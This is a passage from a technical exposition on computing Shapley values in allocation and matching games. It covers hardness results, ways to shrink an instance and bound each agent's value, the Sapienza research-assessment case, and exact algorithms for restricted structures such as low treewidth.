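The proof does not directly cover the assignment game, in which buyers pair only with sellers. Player y₀ can pair with buyers and sellers alike, so the enlarged graph no longer has two separate sides.

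### What is known

Aziz and de Keijzer showed that the Shapley value is easy to compute in matching games where every player has at most two possible partners, and asked whether the same holds for any interesting class with three or more. According to Benedek and colleagues, Bousquet answered in 2015 with a polynomial-time method for trees with equal connections, and Kumabe and Maehara answered in 2020 with a very fast method for convex matching games with capacities. *The Tractability of the Shapley Value over Bounded Treewidth Matching Games* (2017) extended the tree result to all graphs of low treewidth.

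Greco, Lupia and Scarcello proved a similar result for allocation games in 2015, in *Structural Tractability of Shapley and Banzhaf Values in Allocation Games*. They measured the treewidth of a graph that connects any two agents who want the same good, whereas the 2020 paper measures the treewidth of the graph that connects agents to goods. If 50 agents want one good, the 2015 graph connects all 50 with one another and has treewidth 49. The 2020 graph is a star, which is a tree and so has treewidth 1.

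The table gives the year each result first appeared, counting preprints and conference papers. "Equal" means all goods or connections are worth the same, and "common" means a good is worth the same to everyone who can use it.

| Game | Values | Restriction on the graph | Exact Shapley value | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced subgraph | Any | None | Polynomial time | 1994 |
| Allocation | Common | None | #P-complete | 2012 |
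| Allocation | Equal | None | #P-hard | 2020 |
| Allocation | Common | At most two agents want each good | Polynomial time | 2015 |
| Allocation | Common | Low treewidth, rival agents connected | Polynomial time | 2015 |
| Allocation | Common | Low treewidth, agents connected to goods | Polynomial time | 2020 |
| Allocation | Personal | Low treewidth | Left for future work | 2020 |
| Matching | Equal | None | #P-complete | 2013 |
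| Matching | Equal | At most two partners per player | Polynomial time | 2013 |
| Matching | Equal | Tree | Polynomial time | 2015 |
| Matching | Equal | Low treewidth | Polynomial time | 2017 |
| Matching | Unequal | Low treewidth | Open | Posed in 2020 |
| Matching with capacities | Any | Game must be convex | Polynomial time | 2020 |
| Fractional matching, where a player can split between partners | Any | None | Open | Listed in 2022 |

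Greco and colleagues also credit Aziz and de Keijzer with solving matching games with unequal connections and at most two partners per player. The 2013 proof assumes equal connections, but the result also holds for unequal ones, because a player's contribution depends only on the unbroken rows of present players on either side, and there are at most about n² pairs of such rows.

Methods listed as "polynomial time" in the table can still be slow. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (2022) points out that in the method for matching games, the power of n in the running time may grow with the treewidth. In its own method, for games in which a coalition's worth depends on whether its members are connected, a higher treewidth increases only the constant factor.

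### The case left open in 2020

For matching games on graphs of low treewidth, Benedek and colleagues report a result only for equal connections. The case of unequal connections still appears to be open as of December 2026.

The difficulty is the number of different amounts a player can add to a coalition's value. In a matching game where every connection is worth 1, a player adds either 0 or 1, so it is enough to count the coalitions of each size to which the player adds 1. In an allocation game with common values and one good per agent, an agent adds either nothing or the value of one good, so there are at most as many positive amounts as goods. In a matching game with unequal connections, a player's arrival can cause a chain of players to change partners. The player then adds the value of the first connection, minus the value of the second, plus the value of the third, and so on, so different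 chains can give different amounts.

On a tree this is still manageable. Place the player r at the top, with the other players hanging below. Write a(r) for what r adds to the members of the coalition below it, and w(r, s) for the value of the connection between r and a player s directly underneath. Then

$$a(r) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{s}\big[\,w(r,s) - a(s)\,\big]\Big),$$

where s runs over the members of the coalition directly below r. Player r either stays unmatched or pairs with some s, and pairing with s costs the group what s was adding further down. If r can pair with s for 5, and s can pair with a third player for 3, then r adds 5 − 3 = 2.

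Each possible amount corresponds to one path down the tree, and a tree with n players has fewer than n such paths. An algorithm can therefore start at the bottom and count the coalitions by size and by amount in polynomial time. The same recursion works for allocation games with personal values if the graph of agents and goods is a tree and each agent takes one good.

The method may have to track exponentially many amounts once the graph has cycles. For example, a row of m triangles joined at their corners has treewidth 2 but 2^m routes from one end to the other, and each route may lead to a different amount. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a better method might not need to track the amounts separately. The algorithms of Greco and colleagues have a related difficulty because they describe coalitions by logical formulas, which have no built-in way of handling weights.

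### Limits of the hardness results

A #P-hardness proof concerns methods that must work on every game. The games that Greco and colleagues construct combine an agent who wants every good with the pattern of interests that made the original counting problem hard. A real group may have a much simpler pattern. If the original graph is close to a tree, so are the graphs of the games in the proof, because the agent who wants every good raises the treewidth by at most 1 and a chain adds nothing further. However, a graph with few connections is not necessarily simple. Greco and colleagues point out that counting perfect matchings is #P-hard even on graphs where each node has three connections.

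The proofs also need exact Shapley values. Suppose the two Shapley values in the chain example are estimated with errors of about 1%, 7/10 as 0.707 and 16/21 as 0.754. The equations become t + 5f = 8.79 and t + 6f = 10.32, which give f = 1.53 and t = 1.14, so the count is 2.67 instead of 5. Longer chains magnify such errors, so a fast method for estimating Shapley values would not give a fast method for counting. Allocation and matching games both have such an estimation method, an FPRAS.

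Some other games are not expected to have such an algorithm. In a *weighted voting game*, each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if it reaches a quota. Aziz and de Keijzer note that even deciding whether a player's Shapley value is above zero is NP-complete in these games. An estimate with a small relative error would answer that question, because it must be zero when the true value is zero and positive otherwise. In an allocation game the question is trivial, since any agent who wants a good of positive value adds that value when arriving first.

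#P-hardness describes how the work grows with the number of agents, not how long a game of a particular size takes. At a millisecond per matching problem, computing the worth of every coalition takes about 17 minutes for 20 agents, 9 hours for 25 and 12 days for 30. Faster methods than trying every coalition may also exist. If P ≠ NP, no exact method runs in polynomial time on every game, but this does not rule out a method whose number of steps grows by 1% with each additional agent. At that rate, 1,000 agents would multiply the work by only about 21,000.

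## Shrinking the instance and bounding each agent's value

Many real instances can be shrunk without changing any Shapley value, because some goods never affect the worth of any coalition and some agents add the same amount to every coalition they join. Deleting these goods and agents can reduce a problem with thousands of agents to one with hundreds. For the remaining agents, upper and lower bounds on the Shapley value limit the error of any estimate that lies between them.

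The deletions are cheap. They take one matching problem for the whole group, plus one for each agent with that agent left out.

### Goods that no coalition needs

The first step is to delete every good of value 0, which leaves the worth of every coalition unchanged. Later steps depend on which agents want the same good, and a worthless good can link agents who otherwise have no goods in common. Lupia and colleagues give the example of three researchers whose only joint paper scored 0. Once that paper is deleted, each researcher becomes a separate problem with an immediate answer. If values differ between agents, a good that is worthless to only one agent is removed from that agent's list.

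The next step is to find one best assignment for the whole group and delete every good that it leaves unused. Greco and Scarcello proved that the deletion never lowers any coalition's worth, even if a small coalition might want one of the deleted goods.

The result also follows from Shapley's observation that an agent and a good are complements, so a good never adds less value when more agents are present. If a best assignment leaves a good unused, that good adds nothing to the whole group, and therefore nothing to any smaller coalition. The same assignment is still a best one after the good is deleted, so the argument applies again to the next unused good.

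All the deleted goods must be unused in the *same* best assignment. Suppose an agent can take only one of two goods, each worth 5. One best assignment leaves out the first good and another leaves out the second, but deleting both would cut the agent's worth from 5 to 0.

This rule lets a university compute Shapley values from the publications it submitted, which are the only ones with an official grade. If several selections are equally good, they all give the same values, as they did for the two researchers with eight publications.

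### Agents who can leave the game

Because marginals are decreasing, each remaining agent adds at most its worth alone to any coalition, and at least what it adds to the coalition of all other agents. If these two bounds are equal, the agent adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is its Shapley value.

We can then remove such an agent from the game, because its presence raises every coalition's worth by the same fixed amount and so doesn't change what any other agent adds to a coalition.

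The goods that the removed agent holds in the best assignment can also be deleted. The agent values these goods as much as anything it could get alone, and the other agents' goods form a best assignment for the others. Some best assignment for the remaining agents therefore leaves the removed agent's goods unused, which is the condition for deleting them. This holds even if some of the remaining agents want those goods.

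One pass through the agents is enough, because removing an agent in this way leaves both numbers unchanged for every other agent.

Lupia and colleagues illustrate the method with three agents, a₁, a₂ and a₃, who can each take one of four goods worth 3, 2, 1 and 1.

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| {a₁} | 3 |
| {a₂} | 3 |
| {a₃} | 1 |
| {a₁, a₂} | 5 |
| {a₁, a₃} | 4 |
| {a₂, a₃} | 4 |
| all three | 6 |

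The best assignment uses the goods worth 3, 2 and 1, so we can remove the other good worth 1. Agent a₃ is worth 1 alone and adds 6 − 5 = 1 to the value of the other two, so its Shapley value is 1 and we can remove it too. Each of the two remaining agents adds 3 when first and 2 when second, so their Shapley values are 2.5 each. The full formula for three agents gives the same values, 15/6, 15/6 and 6/6.

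The rule extends from single agents to groups. Lupia and colleagues show that if the worth of a group and the worth of the remaining agents add up to the worth of all the agents, the two sides are separate games. There are too many groups to try them all, so they tested single agents.

### Goods that one agent never needs

In a best assignment for any coalition, each agent receives goods worth at least its marginal contribution to that coalition, because the other members can't hold more than they could get without it. That contribution is at least as large as the agent's marginal contribution to all the other agents. So if agents take one good each, an agent never receives a good that it values at less than its marginal contribution to all the others. Such a good can be removed from the agent's list, even if it still matters to the group.

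Suppose agents A and B both want two goods worth 6 and 4, and agents D and E both want two goods worth 2 and 1. Agent B would also accept the good worth 2. All four agents together are worth 13, and the other three are worth 9 without B, so B adds 4. Since this exceeds 2, the good worth 2 can be removed from B's list, which splits the group into two pairs. A and B then have Shapley values of 5 each, and D and E have 1.5 each. The single-agent test would not have found this split, because each agent is worth more alone than it adds to the other three.

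For agents who can take two goods, Lupia and colleagues apply the threshold to the good's value plus the value of the best other good on the agent's list. With a limit of k goods, the sum includes the best k − 1 others. The comparison has to be strict because an agent who wants only one good, which nobody else wants, contributes exactly that good's value and still needs it.

### Splitting the rest into separate groups

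Finally, the game can be split using a graph that connects two agents if they want the same good. Directly connected agents are *neighbours*. A *connected component* is a set of agents who are linked to one another, directly or through others, and to nobody else. A coalition's worth is the sum of what its members in each component can achieve, so by additivity each agent's Shapley value is the same as in the game restricted to its own component.

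A hundred agents form about 10³⁰ coalitions, but if they fall into ten components of ten agents each, only 10 × 1,024 coalitions need to be evaluated.

### What the valuations must satisfy

Lupia and colleagues state their rules for common values, but the arguments also work for personal values. Some of the arguments require the value of an agent's goods to be the sum of the goods' separate values, subject to a limit on the number of goods.

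| Deletion | Condition |
|---|---|
| A worthless good | The good adds nothing to any bundle |
| Goods unused in one best assignment | Each agent's values add up |
| An agent whose worth alone equals its marginal contribution to everyone else | Decreasing marginals |
| A good that one agent never needs | Decreasing marginals, and values that add up |
| Splitting into components | None |

When agents value bundles, deleting goods that the best assignment leaves unused can change the worth of a smaller coalition. Suppose one agent would pay 10 for a desk and a lamp together but nothing for either alone, and another would pay 12 for the desk. The best assignment gives the desk to the second agent and leaves the lamp unused. Deleting the lamp, though, would reduce the worth of the first agent alone from 10 to 0.

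The test for single agents fails in matching games, which don't have decreasing marginals. Any two of the three tennis players can win 1 together, but each player is worth 0 alone and adds 0 to the other two. The test would therefore give each player 0, although each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

### Two bounds for free

None of these steps shrinks the four-agent example. The best assignment uses all three goods, every agent has a positive worth alone but adds nothing to the other three, and shared goods link the agents in a chain from 1 to 4.

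The two numbers in the single-agent test already bound the Shapley value. An average of marginal contributions can't be below the smallest of them or above the largest, so

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; v(\{i\}).$$

For agent 1 this gives a range of 0 to 6, and the true value is 23/6. The range is wide because one bound assumes the agent always arrives first and the other assumes it always arrives last.

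### Sharper bounds from the neighbours

Lupia and colleagues narrow the range by looking at which neighbours arrived earlier. Neighbours matter most because only they can directly use the goods an agent wants. If none of them has arrived, the agent adds as much value as it would alone, whoever else is present.

Agent 1's only neighbour is agent 2. In the half of all orders where agent 1 arrives before agent 2, it adds 6. In the other half, it adds between 0, when agents 3 and 4 have both already arrived, and 4, when neither has. Its Shapley value is therefore at least (6 + 0)/2 = 3 and at most (6 + 4)/2 = 5.

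In general, an agent i with d neighbours has 2^d possible sets S of neighbours who came earlier. Write s for the number of agents in S, and F for the set of all the agents who are not neighbours of i. The share of orders in which exactly the neighbours in S come before i is

$$w_S = \frac{s!\,(d-s)!}{(d+1)!},$$

and the bounds are

$$\sum_{S} w_S\,\big[v(S \cup F \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup F)\big] \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_{S} w_S\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

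The lower bound assumes that every agent in F arrives before i, and the upper bound assumes that none do. Because marginal contributions are decreasing, the true value lies between these bounds. Lupia and colleagues write the weight as a sum over the number of agents in F who arrive before i. The sum reduces to this fraction because the positions of agents in F don't affect the order of i and its neighbours.

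Agent 2 has two neighbours, agents 1 and 3, and only agent 4 is in F.

| Neighbours ahead of agent 2 | Share of orders | Agent 2 adds, without agent 4 | Agent 2 adds, with agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 |

Agent 4 makes a difference only when both neighbours are already there, so the bounds are close together, at 11/3 and 13/3.

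| Agent | Simple bounds | Sharper bounds | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 23/6 |
| 2 | 0 to 6 | 11/3 to 13/3 | 23/6 |
| 3 | 0 to 4 | 7/3 to 4 | 17/6 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 3/2 |

Properties of the Shapley value can tighten these ranges further with negligible extra computation. Agents 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so by symmetry the narrower range for agent 2 also applies to agent 1. The four lower bounds then add up to 32/3. Since the values must add up to 12, no agent's value can be more than 4/3 above its lower bound. This lowers agent 3's upper bound from 4 to 11/3.

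### What the sharper bounds cost

Each set of earlier neighbours requires solving four matching problems, two for each bound. The work doubles with every additional neighbour, while the total number of agents only affects how long each matching takes. In tests by Lupia and colleagues, computing the bounds took less time for a game with 50 agents than for one with 40, because the running time depends so heavily on the number of neighbours. The lower bound takes longer to compute because its coalitions include all the agents in F.

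The two bounds are equal if the agents in F never make a difference. This always holds when F is empty, meaning that the agent is a neighbour of everyone in its component. The sum is then the exact formula for the Shapley value.

Lupia and colleagues hoped to find bounds whose computation time could be adjusted to the time available. Their argument already allows this, because it doesn't depend on the agents in the enumerated sets being neighbours. One can choose any set of other agents, enumerate every subset of them that could have come earlier, and treat everyone else as F.

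- If the chosen set is empty, the result is the simple pair of bounds.
- If it contains the neighbours, the result is the sharper pair.
- If it contains all the other agents, the result is the exact value.

Adding an agent to the set doubles the work and never widens the range. Choosing agents 2 and 3 instead of agent 2 alone narrows agent 1's range from 3–5 to 11/3–13/3. Full enumeration is infeasible for an agent with 40 neighbours, but one could still choose the 15 who compete with it most closely.

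### The researchers of Sapienza University

Sapienza University of Rome, the largest university in Italy, took part in the national research assessment for 2011–2014. Most researchers could submit at most two publications, down from three. A national agency scored each publication 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1, and the university's research funding for the following years was proportional to its total score.

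The agency also published scores for parts of each university. A department's score was the sum of the scores of the publications formally credited to its members, so it depended on which of several equally good assignments the university chose. Members of PhD committees got the scores of the best submitted publications they had co-written, regardless of who was formally credited. Two co-authors could both count the same publication, so the scores didn't add up to the total.

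Lupia and colleagues instead used the Shapley value to divide Sapienza's total. Demetrescu, Lupia and colleagues (2019), in *On the Shapley value and its application to the Italian VQR*, compared the result with the official scores and found significant differences, both for individuals and for parts of the university.

The model includes only the publications the university selected for submission, so that selection had already removed the goods unused in a best assignment. The other steps reduced the problem as follows.

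| Step | Deleted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3,562 researchers, 5,909 publications |
| Researchers without publications | 370 researchers | 3,192 researchers |
| Publications worth 0 | 2,323 publications | 3,586 publications |
| Researchers whose worth alone equals their marginal contribution | 2,427 researchers, including the 370 | 1,135 researchers |
| Splitting into components | – | 156 components, the largest with 691 researchers |
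| Publications that a researcher never needs | – | 159 components, the largest with 685 researchers |

Lupia and colleagues don't state that the 2,427 include the 370, but the component sizes only make sense if they do. Otherwise 765 researchers would remain, and the two largest components would contain 706 of them, leaving 59 people, too few for the other 154 components.

The single-agent test determined the values of more than two-thirds of the researchers, using one comparison for each. Deleting publications that a researcher never needs helped much less, removing only six people from the largest component.

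Many publications are worth 0, but some of these zeros may reflect a missing reference table rather than a poor publication. Lupia and colleagues calculated the scores from the agency's tables, which didn't cover every research area. Different scores would link the researchers differently and could leave a larger component.

After these steps, the largest component had 685 researchers, the second-largest had 15, and all the others had fewer than 10. Trying every coalition takes a few milliseconds for the small components and is also feasible for the one with 15, which gives exact Shapley values for 2,877 of the 3,562 researchers, or 81%. The largest component is down from 1,176 researchers in the original graph, but it is still far too large for trying every coalition.

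### Bounds for the last 685 researchers

The simple bounds for this component took less than three minutes to compute. The sharper lower bounds took about 160 hours, even with many computations running in parallel. Lupia and colleagues computed these lower bounds for the 681 researchers with at most 19 neighbours. A researcher with 19 neighbours has 524,288 possible sets of earlier neighbours, about a thousand times as many as a researcher with nine.

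For the other four researchers, they used the marginal contribution to everyone else as the lower bound. Enumerating any 19 of each one's neighbours would have given a bound at least as high and taken about as much work as the hardest of the other 681 cases.

The bounds were very good in the smaller tests. In a game with 26 researchers, the upper and lower bounds coincided for everyone, which gave all the exact values. The large component was harder, and Lupia and colleagues reported in the 2016 workshop version of their paper how close the two bounds were for its 685 values.

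| Precision | Researchers | Share of the component |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 53 | 8% |
| Within 5% | 204 | 30% |
| Within 10% | 362 | 53% |
| Within 30% | 581 | 85% |

The rows are cumulative, so 104 researchers were not even within 30%. These margins are too wide for dividing money between people. The authors said at the time that they could not fully analyse the component.

The lower bounds also helped with random sampling, which estimates a Shapley value to within a fixed amount. Turning that amount into a percentage requires knowing that the value is not too close to zero. The bounds were above zero for all 685 researchers, which allowed the later version of the paper to estimate every value to within 5%. Greco and colleagues later computed exact values for the component in about 19 minutes by exploiting its structure, though with a limit of one publication per researcher instead of two.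 They compare this with 160 hours for the earlier approximation, but those hours were spent computing the lower bounds.

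## Exact computation where the structure allows it

After the shrinking steps, each remaining group of agents is a separate game, and different groups may need different methods. Exact Shapley values are feasible to compute for a group that has few agents, few types of agent, at most two interested agents per good, or low treewidth.

| Feature of the group | How to test for it | What the method requires | Work |
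|---|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Count them | Each worth is quick to compute | 2ⁿ worths |
| Few types of agent | Collect agents with identical lists of goods | Each worth is quick to compute | One worth for each combination of head counts |
| At most two agents want each good | Count the agents interested in each good | Common values, one good per agent | One pass over the agents for each distinct value |
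| Low treewidth | Run a program that searches for tree decompositions | Common values, one good per agent | Polynomial in n, but growing very fast with treewidth |

### Trying every coalition

The usual formula works through marginal contributions agent by agent, so a program that follows it literally computes the same worths many times. It is cheaper to compute each worth once and pass it on to all the agents. In a game with n agents, the worth of a coalition C with c members enters every agent's Shapley value:

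- it adds v(C) × (c−1)!(n−c)!/n! for each member of C;
- it subtracts v(C) × c!(n−1−c)!/n! for each agent outside C.

In the four-agent example, the coalition {2,3} is worth 10. The weights for members and non-members are both 1/12, so this coalition adds 5/6 to the Shapley values of agents 2 and 3 each and subtracts 5/6 from those of agents 1 and 4 each.

A game with 26 agents has 67,108,864 coalitions. Lupia and colleagues number them from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and use the binary digits of each number to mark the members. Several threads work through the numbers in parallel and keep separate totals, which the program adds up at the end. Lupia and colleagues used this program to check their estimates in games with 15, 23 and 26 agents. The Hungarian algorithm builds a matching one agent at a time, so a program that reaches each coalition by adding one agent to a smaller coalition needs about n² steps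 per coalition instead of n³.

Some coalitions don't need a matching at all, because a coalition that falls into unconnected parts is worth the sum of its parts. Greco and colleagues point out that this places allocation games within a model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which only connected agents can cooperate. It is therefore enough to compute the worths of *connected* coalitions, whose members are all linked to one another through shared goods inside the coalition. For a connected coalition S with s members and b neighbours outside it,

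$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,b!}{(s+b)!}\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S \text{ next to } i} \frac{s!\,(b-1)!}{(s+b)!}\,v(S).$$

The first sum runs over the connected coalitions S that contain agent i, and the second over those that have i as a neighbour. The first weight is the chance that i arrives last among the members of S and before all of S's neighbours. The second is the chance that i arrives after all of S and before S's other neighbours.

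For agent 1 in the example, the coalitions {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4} contribute 3, 5/3, 1 and 3. The coalitions {2}, {2,3} and {2,3,4} take away 1, 5/6 and 3, which leaves 23/6.

The saving depends on which agents share goods. A chain of 40 agents, each sharing a good with the next, has only 820 connected coalitions. If one agent instead shares a different good with each of the other 39, there are more than 2³⁹, because any set containing the central agent is connected. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* notes the same limitation of a 2013 algorithm by Michalak and colleagues, which handled a network of 36 people but not the full network of 69.

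### Agents of the same type

Agents of the same type are interchangeable, so a coalition's worth depends only on how many agents of each type it contains. With three types of 20 agents each, a coalition contains between 0 and 20 agents of each type, so there are 21³ = 9,261 worths to compute, compared with more than 10¹⁸ coalitions.

Suppose three agents of type A want only a good worth 6, and two agents of type B want that good or another one worth 4. The 32 coalitions have only 12 different combinations of the number of type A agents and the number of type B agents.

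| | No A | One A | Two A | Three A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One B | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent of type A adds 6 if it arrives first, which happens in 1/5 of the orders. It adds 4 if the only agent before it is of type B. There are two such one-agent coalitions, each with weight 1/20, so its Shapley value is 6/5 + 4/10 = 1.6. The three agents of type A therefore get 4.8 in total. By efficiency, the two agents of type B share the remaining 10 − 4.8 = 5.2 and get 2.6 each.

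In general, the program multiplies each marginal contribution by the number of coalitions with the same head counts and by the weight for their size. Aziz and de Keijzer credit the method to Ueda and colleagues. It takes polynomial time for any fixed number of types and also covers personal values and agents who can hold several goods.

The number of types affects the amount of computation much more than the number of agents does. Sixty agents in six types of ten require computing about 1.8 million coalition worths, but sixty agents in twelve types of five require about 2.2 billion.

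Agents with identical lists of goods, values and capacities always have the same type, so sorting the lists finds most of the types, but it can miss some. In the four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 are interchangeable although only agent 2 wants Y, because adding Y to agent 1's list would make the two lists identical without changing the worth of any coalition.

### One value level at a time

When goods have common values and each agent takes one, an agent adds to a coalition either nothing or the value of a single good. Greco and colleagues therefore replace marginal contributions with counts. For each agent, distinct value w and coalition size, they count the coalitions to which the agent adds at least w.

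Write w₁ < w₂ < … < w_m for the distinct positive values of the goods, and set w₀ = 0. Write p_ℓ(i) for the chance that agent i adds at least w_ℓ when the agents arrive in random order. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} (w_\ell - w_{\ell-1})\; p_\ell(i).$$

The formula adds up an agent's contribution in steps. In the example, where the values are 2, 4 and 6, the contribution of an agent who adds 4 includes the steps from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, but not the step from 4 to 6.

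The chance p_ℓ(i) is agent i's Shapley value in the simpler game that keeps only the goods worth at least w_ℓ and treats each as worth 1. A coalition's worth splits in the same way. Agents 1 and 2 can use two goods worth at least 2, two worth at least 4 and one worth at least 6. The values rise in steps of 2, so the coalition is worth 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10. Any method for computing the Shapley value with goods of equal value therefore also works for common values, with one run for each distinct value.

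### Goods that at most two agents want

If at most two agents want each good, the chances follow from counting agents and goods. We can draw each agent as a node and each good as a line between the two agents who want it. The goods worth at least a given level then connect the agents into groups.

A connected group of c agents has at least c − 1 goods. If it has exactly c − 1, the lines form a tree, and the group is one good short when everyone has arrived.

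- Suppose agent i arrives while some other member of the group is still missing. Every member present can take the good that leads towards the missing agent. These goods are all different, so everyone is served, and i adds at least the value of the level.
- Suppose agent i arrives last. The c agents have only c − 1 goods at this level, so i adds less.

Each agent in a group of c arrives last in 1/c of the orders, so its chance of not arriving last is 1 − 1/c. An agent who wants no good at the level forms a group of one, so its chance is 0.

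If the group has c goods or more, the chance is 1, because every agent in the group always gets a good. The extra good may belong to one agent alone, be a second good that the same two agents share, or close a cycle. In each case, one agent can take the extra good, and then, working outwards from that agent, every other agent takes the good that links it to the previous one.

The four-agent example satisfies the condition because agents 1 and 2 want X, agents 2 and 3 want Y, and agents 3 and 4 want Z.

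| Level | Goods that count | Connected groups | Chance of adding at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X, Y, Z | {1,2,3,4} | 3/4 for everyone |
| 4 | X, Y | {1,2,3}, {4} | 2/3 for agents 1, 2 and 3, 0 for agent 4 |
| 6 | X | {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 1/2 for agents 1 and 2, 0 for agents 3 and 4 |

Each step is worth 2, so

$$\phi_1 = 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + 2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{23}{6}.$$

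Agent 2 has the same chances and value as agent 1. Agent 3 gets 3/2 + 4/3 = 17/6, and agent 4 gets 3/2. The Banzhaf value is computed the same way, but with a different chance. All c − 1 other members of the group are present in one in 2^(c−1) coalitions, so agent 1's Banzhaf value is 2 × (7/8 + 3/4 + 1/2) = 17/4.

If we add a good W worth 4 that agents 1 and 2 both want, the connected group at levels 2 and 4 has as many goods as agents, so its members' chances rise to 1. Nothing changes at level 6. Agents 1 and 2 get 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 each, agent 3 gets 4 and agent 4 gets 2, which add up to the new total of 16.

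A program can start with the most valuable goods and merge groups as it works down the list. With 1,000 agents and 2,000 distinct values, it makes at most two million additions. The pattern of interests can be arbitrarily complex. In an example from Greco and colleagues, each pair of agents shares a good that interests no one else. With 100 agents, this game has 4,950 goods and a treewidth of at least 99, which is far too high for methods based on treewidth.

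The argument works only if at most two agents want each good and each agent can hold at most one. Three agents who want the same good form a connected group that is two goods short, and each has a chance of only 1/3. Replacing each agent who can hold two goods with two clones may leave four clones wanting the same good. Greco and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time method exists when up to three agents want each good, and they would not be surprised if none does.

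### Identical goods and unlimited appetites

The level formula also gives the Shapley value in some games where agents value the same good differently. Suppose there are m identical goods, such as equivalent parking spaces, and each agent takes at most one. A coalition gives the goods to the members who value them most. At a given level, let k be the number of agents who value the good at least that much. Each of them adds the step up to that level to the coalition's value if it is among the first m of the k to arrive, which happens with probability m/k, or 1 if k ≤ m.

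This reproduces the Shapley values that Bei and colleagues report for their five research proposals. Each proposal can use up to 100,000 dollars of the 200,000 available, so the budget acts like two identical goods. The proposals generate 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of value per dollar. For the best proposal, the steps from the top down are 6.9, 0.1, 1, 1 and 1, and the chances are 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. In thousands, its value is

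$$100\,\big(6.9 + 0.1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{5}\big) = \tfrac{2570}{3}.$$

The other four get 500/3, 470/3, 90 and 40, and the five values add up to 1,310.

Bei and colleagues also show that Shapley values can be computed exactly in polynomial time when goods are divisible and each agent's value is proportional to the share it gets, with no cap. The best assignment then gives each good entirely to the coalition member who values it most, so each good is a separate game with m = 1. The same holds for indivisible goods if agents can take any number of them. If three agents value a good at 10, 6 and 4, their Shapley values for that good are 4 + 2/2 + 4/3 = 19/3, 2/2 + 4/3 = 7/3 and 4/3.

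### Graphs that are almost trees

For other patterns of interest with common values and one good per agent, the graph that connects agents to goods may still be close to a tree. A *tree decomposition* makes this precise. It arranges sets of nodes from the graph, called *bags*, into a tree that satisfies three conditions:

1. every node of the graph is in at least one bag;
2. the two ends of every connection are together in at least one bag;
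3. the bags that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

The *width* of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The graph of the four-agent example is the chain 1–X–2–Y–3–Z–4. Using each connection as a bag ({1,X}, {X,2}, {2,Y} and so on) gives a width of 1.

If agent 4 also wanted X, the graph would contain a cycle. The bags {1,X}, {X,2,Y}, {X,Y,3}, {X,3,Z} and {X,Z,4}, placed in a row, would form a decomposition of width 2.

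A bag separates the graph, so agents and goods on one side can affect those on the other only through the bag's members. A program can therefore summarise the part it has already processed by what matters for the current bag and discard the rest.

Finding a decomposition of the smallest width is NP-hard, though good programs can do it for many graphs that arise in practice. A wider decomposition still gives correct Shapley values, but the computation takes longer.

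### Turning a contribution into a condition

To count the coalitions to which agent i adds at least w, Greco and colleagues need a test that doesn't involve finding a best assignment. They look at the agents who would be affected by i's arrival. Agent i adds at least w to a coalition C exactly when there is a set D of agents and an assignment such that

- i belongs to D;
- if an agent in D receives a good, every member of C who wants that good also belongs to D;
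- every agent in D receives a good worth at least w.

The set D traces the chain of displacements. Suppose agent 1 joins agents 2 and 3 in the example. If agent 1 takes X, agent 2 belongs to D because it also wants X. Agent 2 then takes Y, which brings agent 3 into D, and agent 3 takes Z. All three goods are worth at least 2, so agent 1 adds at least 2. At level 4, the chain fails because no suitable good is left for agent 3.

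This condition can be written in *monadic second-order logic*, whose formulas can refer to sets of nodes or connections as well as to single ones. Courcelle proved in 1990 that any fixed formula of this kind can be checked in linear time on graphs whose treewidth stays below a fixed bound. In 2010, Elberfeld, Jakoby and Tantau extended the result to counting the sets of each size that satisfy a formula. Counting coalitions this way gives the counts that the level formula uses.

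### Counting without listing

The counting uses *dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of the problem and combines their answers. The chain in the example illustrates this for agent 1 at level 4, where only X and Y count. A good is *free* if the coalition's members further along the chain can do without it.

- Y is free if agent 3 is absent, since agent 3 has no other good worth at least 4.
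- X is free if agent 2 is absent, or if agent 2 is present and Y is free.
- Agent 1 adds at least 4 exactly when X is free.

| Agents considered so far | Condition | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Y is free | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | Y is not free | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 and 3 | X is free | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2 and 3 | X is not free | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2, 3 and 4 | X is free | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

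The rows for agents 2 and 3 follow from the two rows above them. Agent 4 wants neither X nor Y, so it can be in or out of any coalition. The weights for coalitions of sizes 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the last row gives 1/4 + 3/12 + 2/12 = 2/3, the same chance found earlier by counting the agents in the group.

The program does not enumerate coalitions. For a chain of 1,000 agents, it uses a table with two rows for each good and at most 1,000 columns, although there are about 10³⁰¹ coalitions. On a branching tree, a good is free if every coalition member directly beyond it has its own free good to move to.

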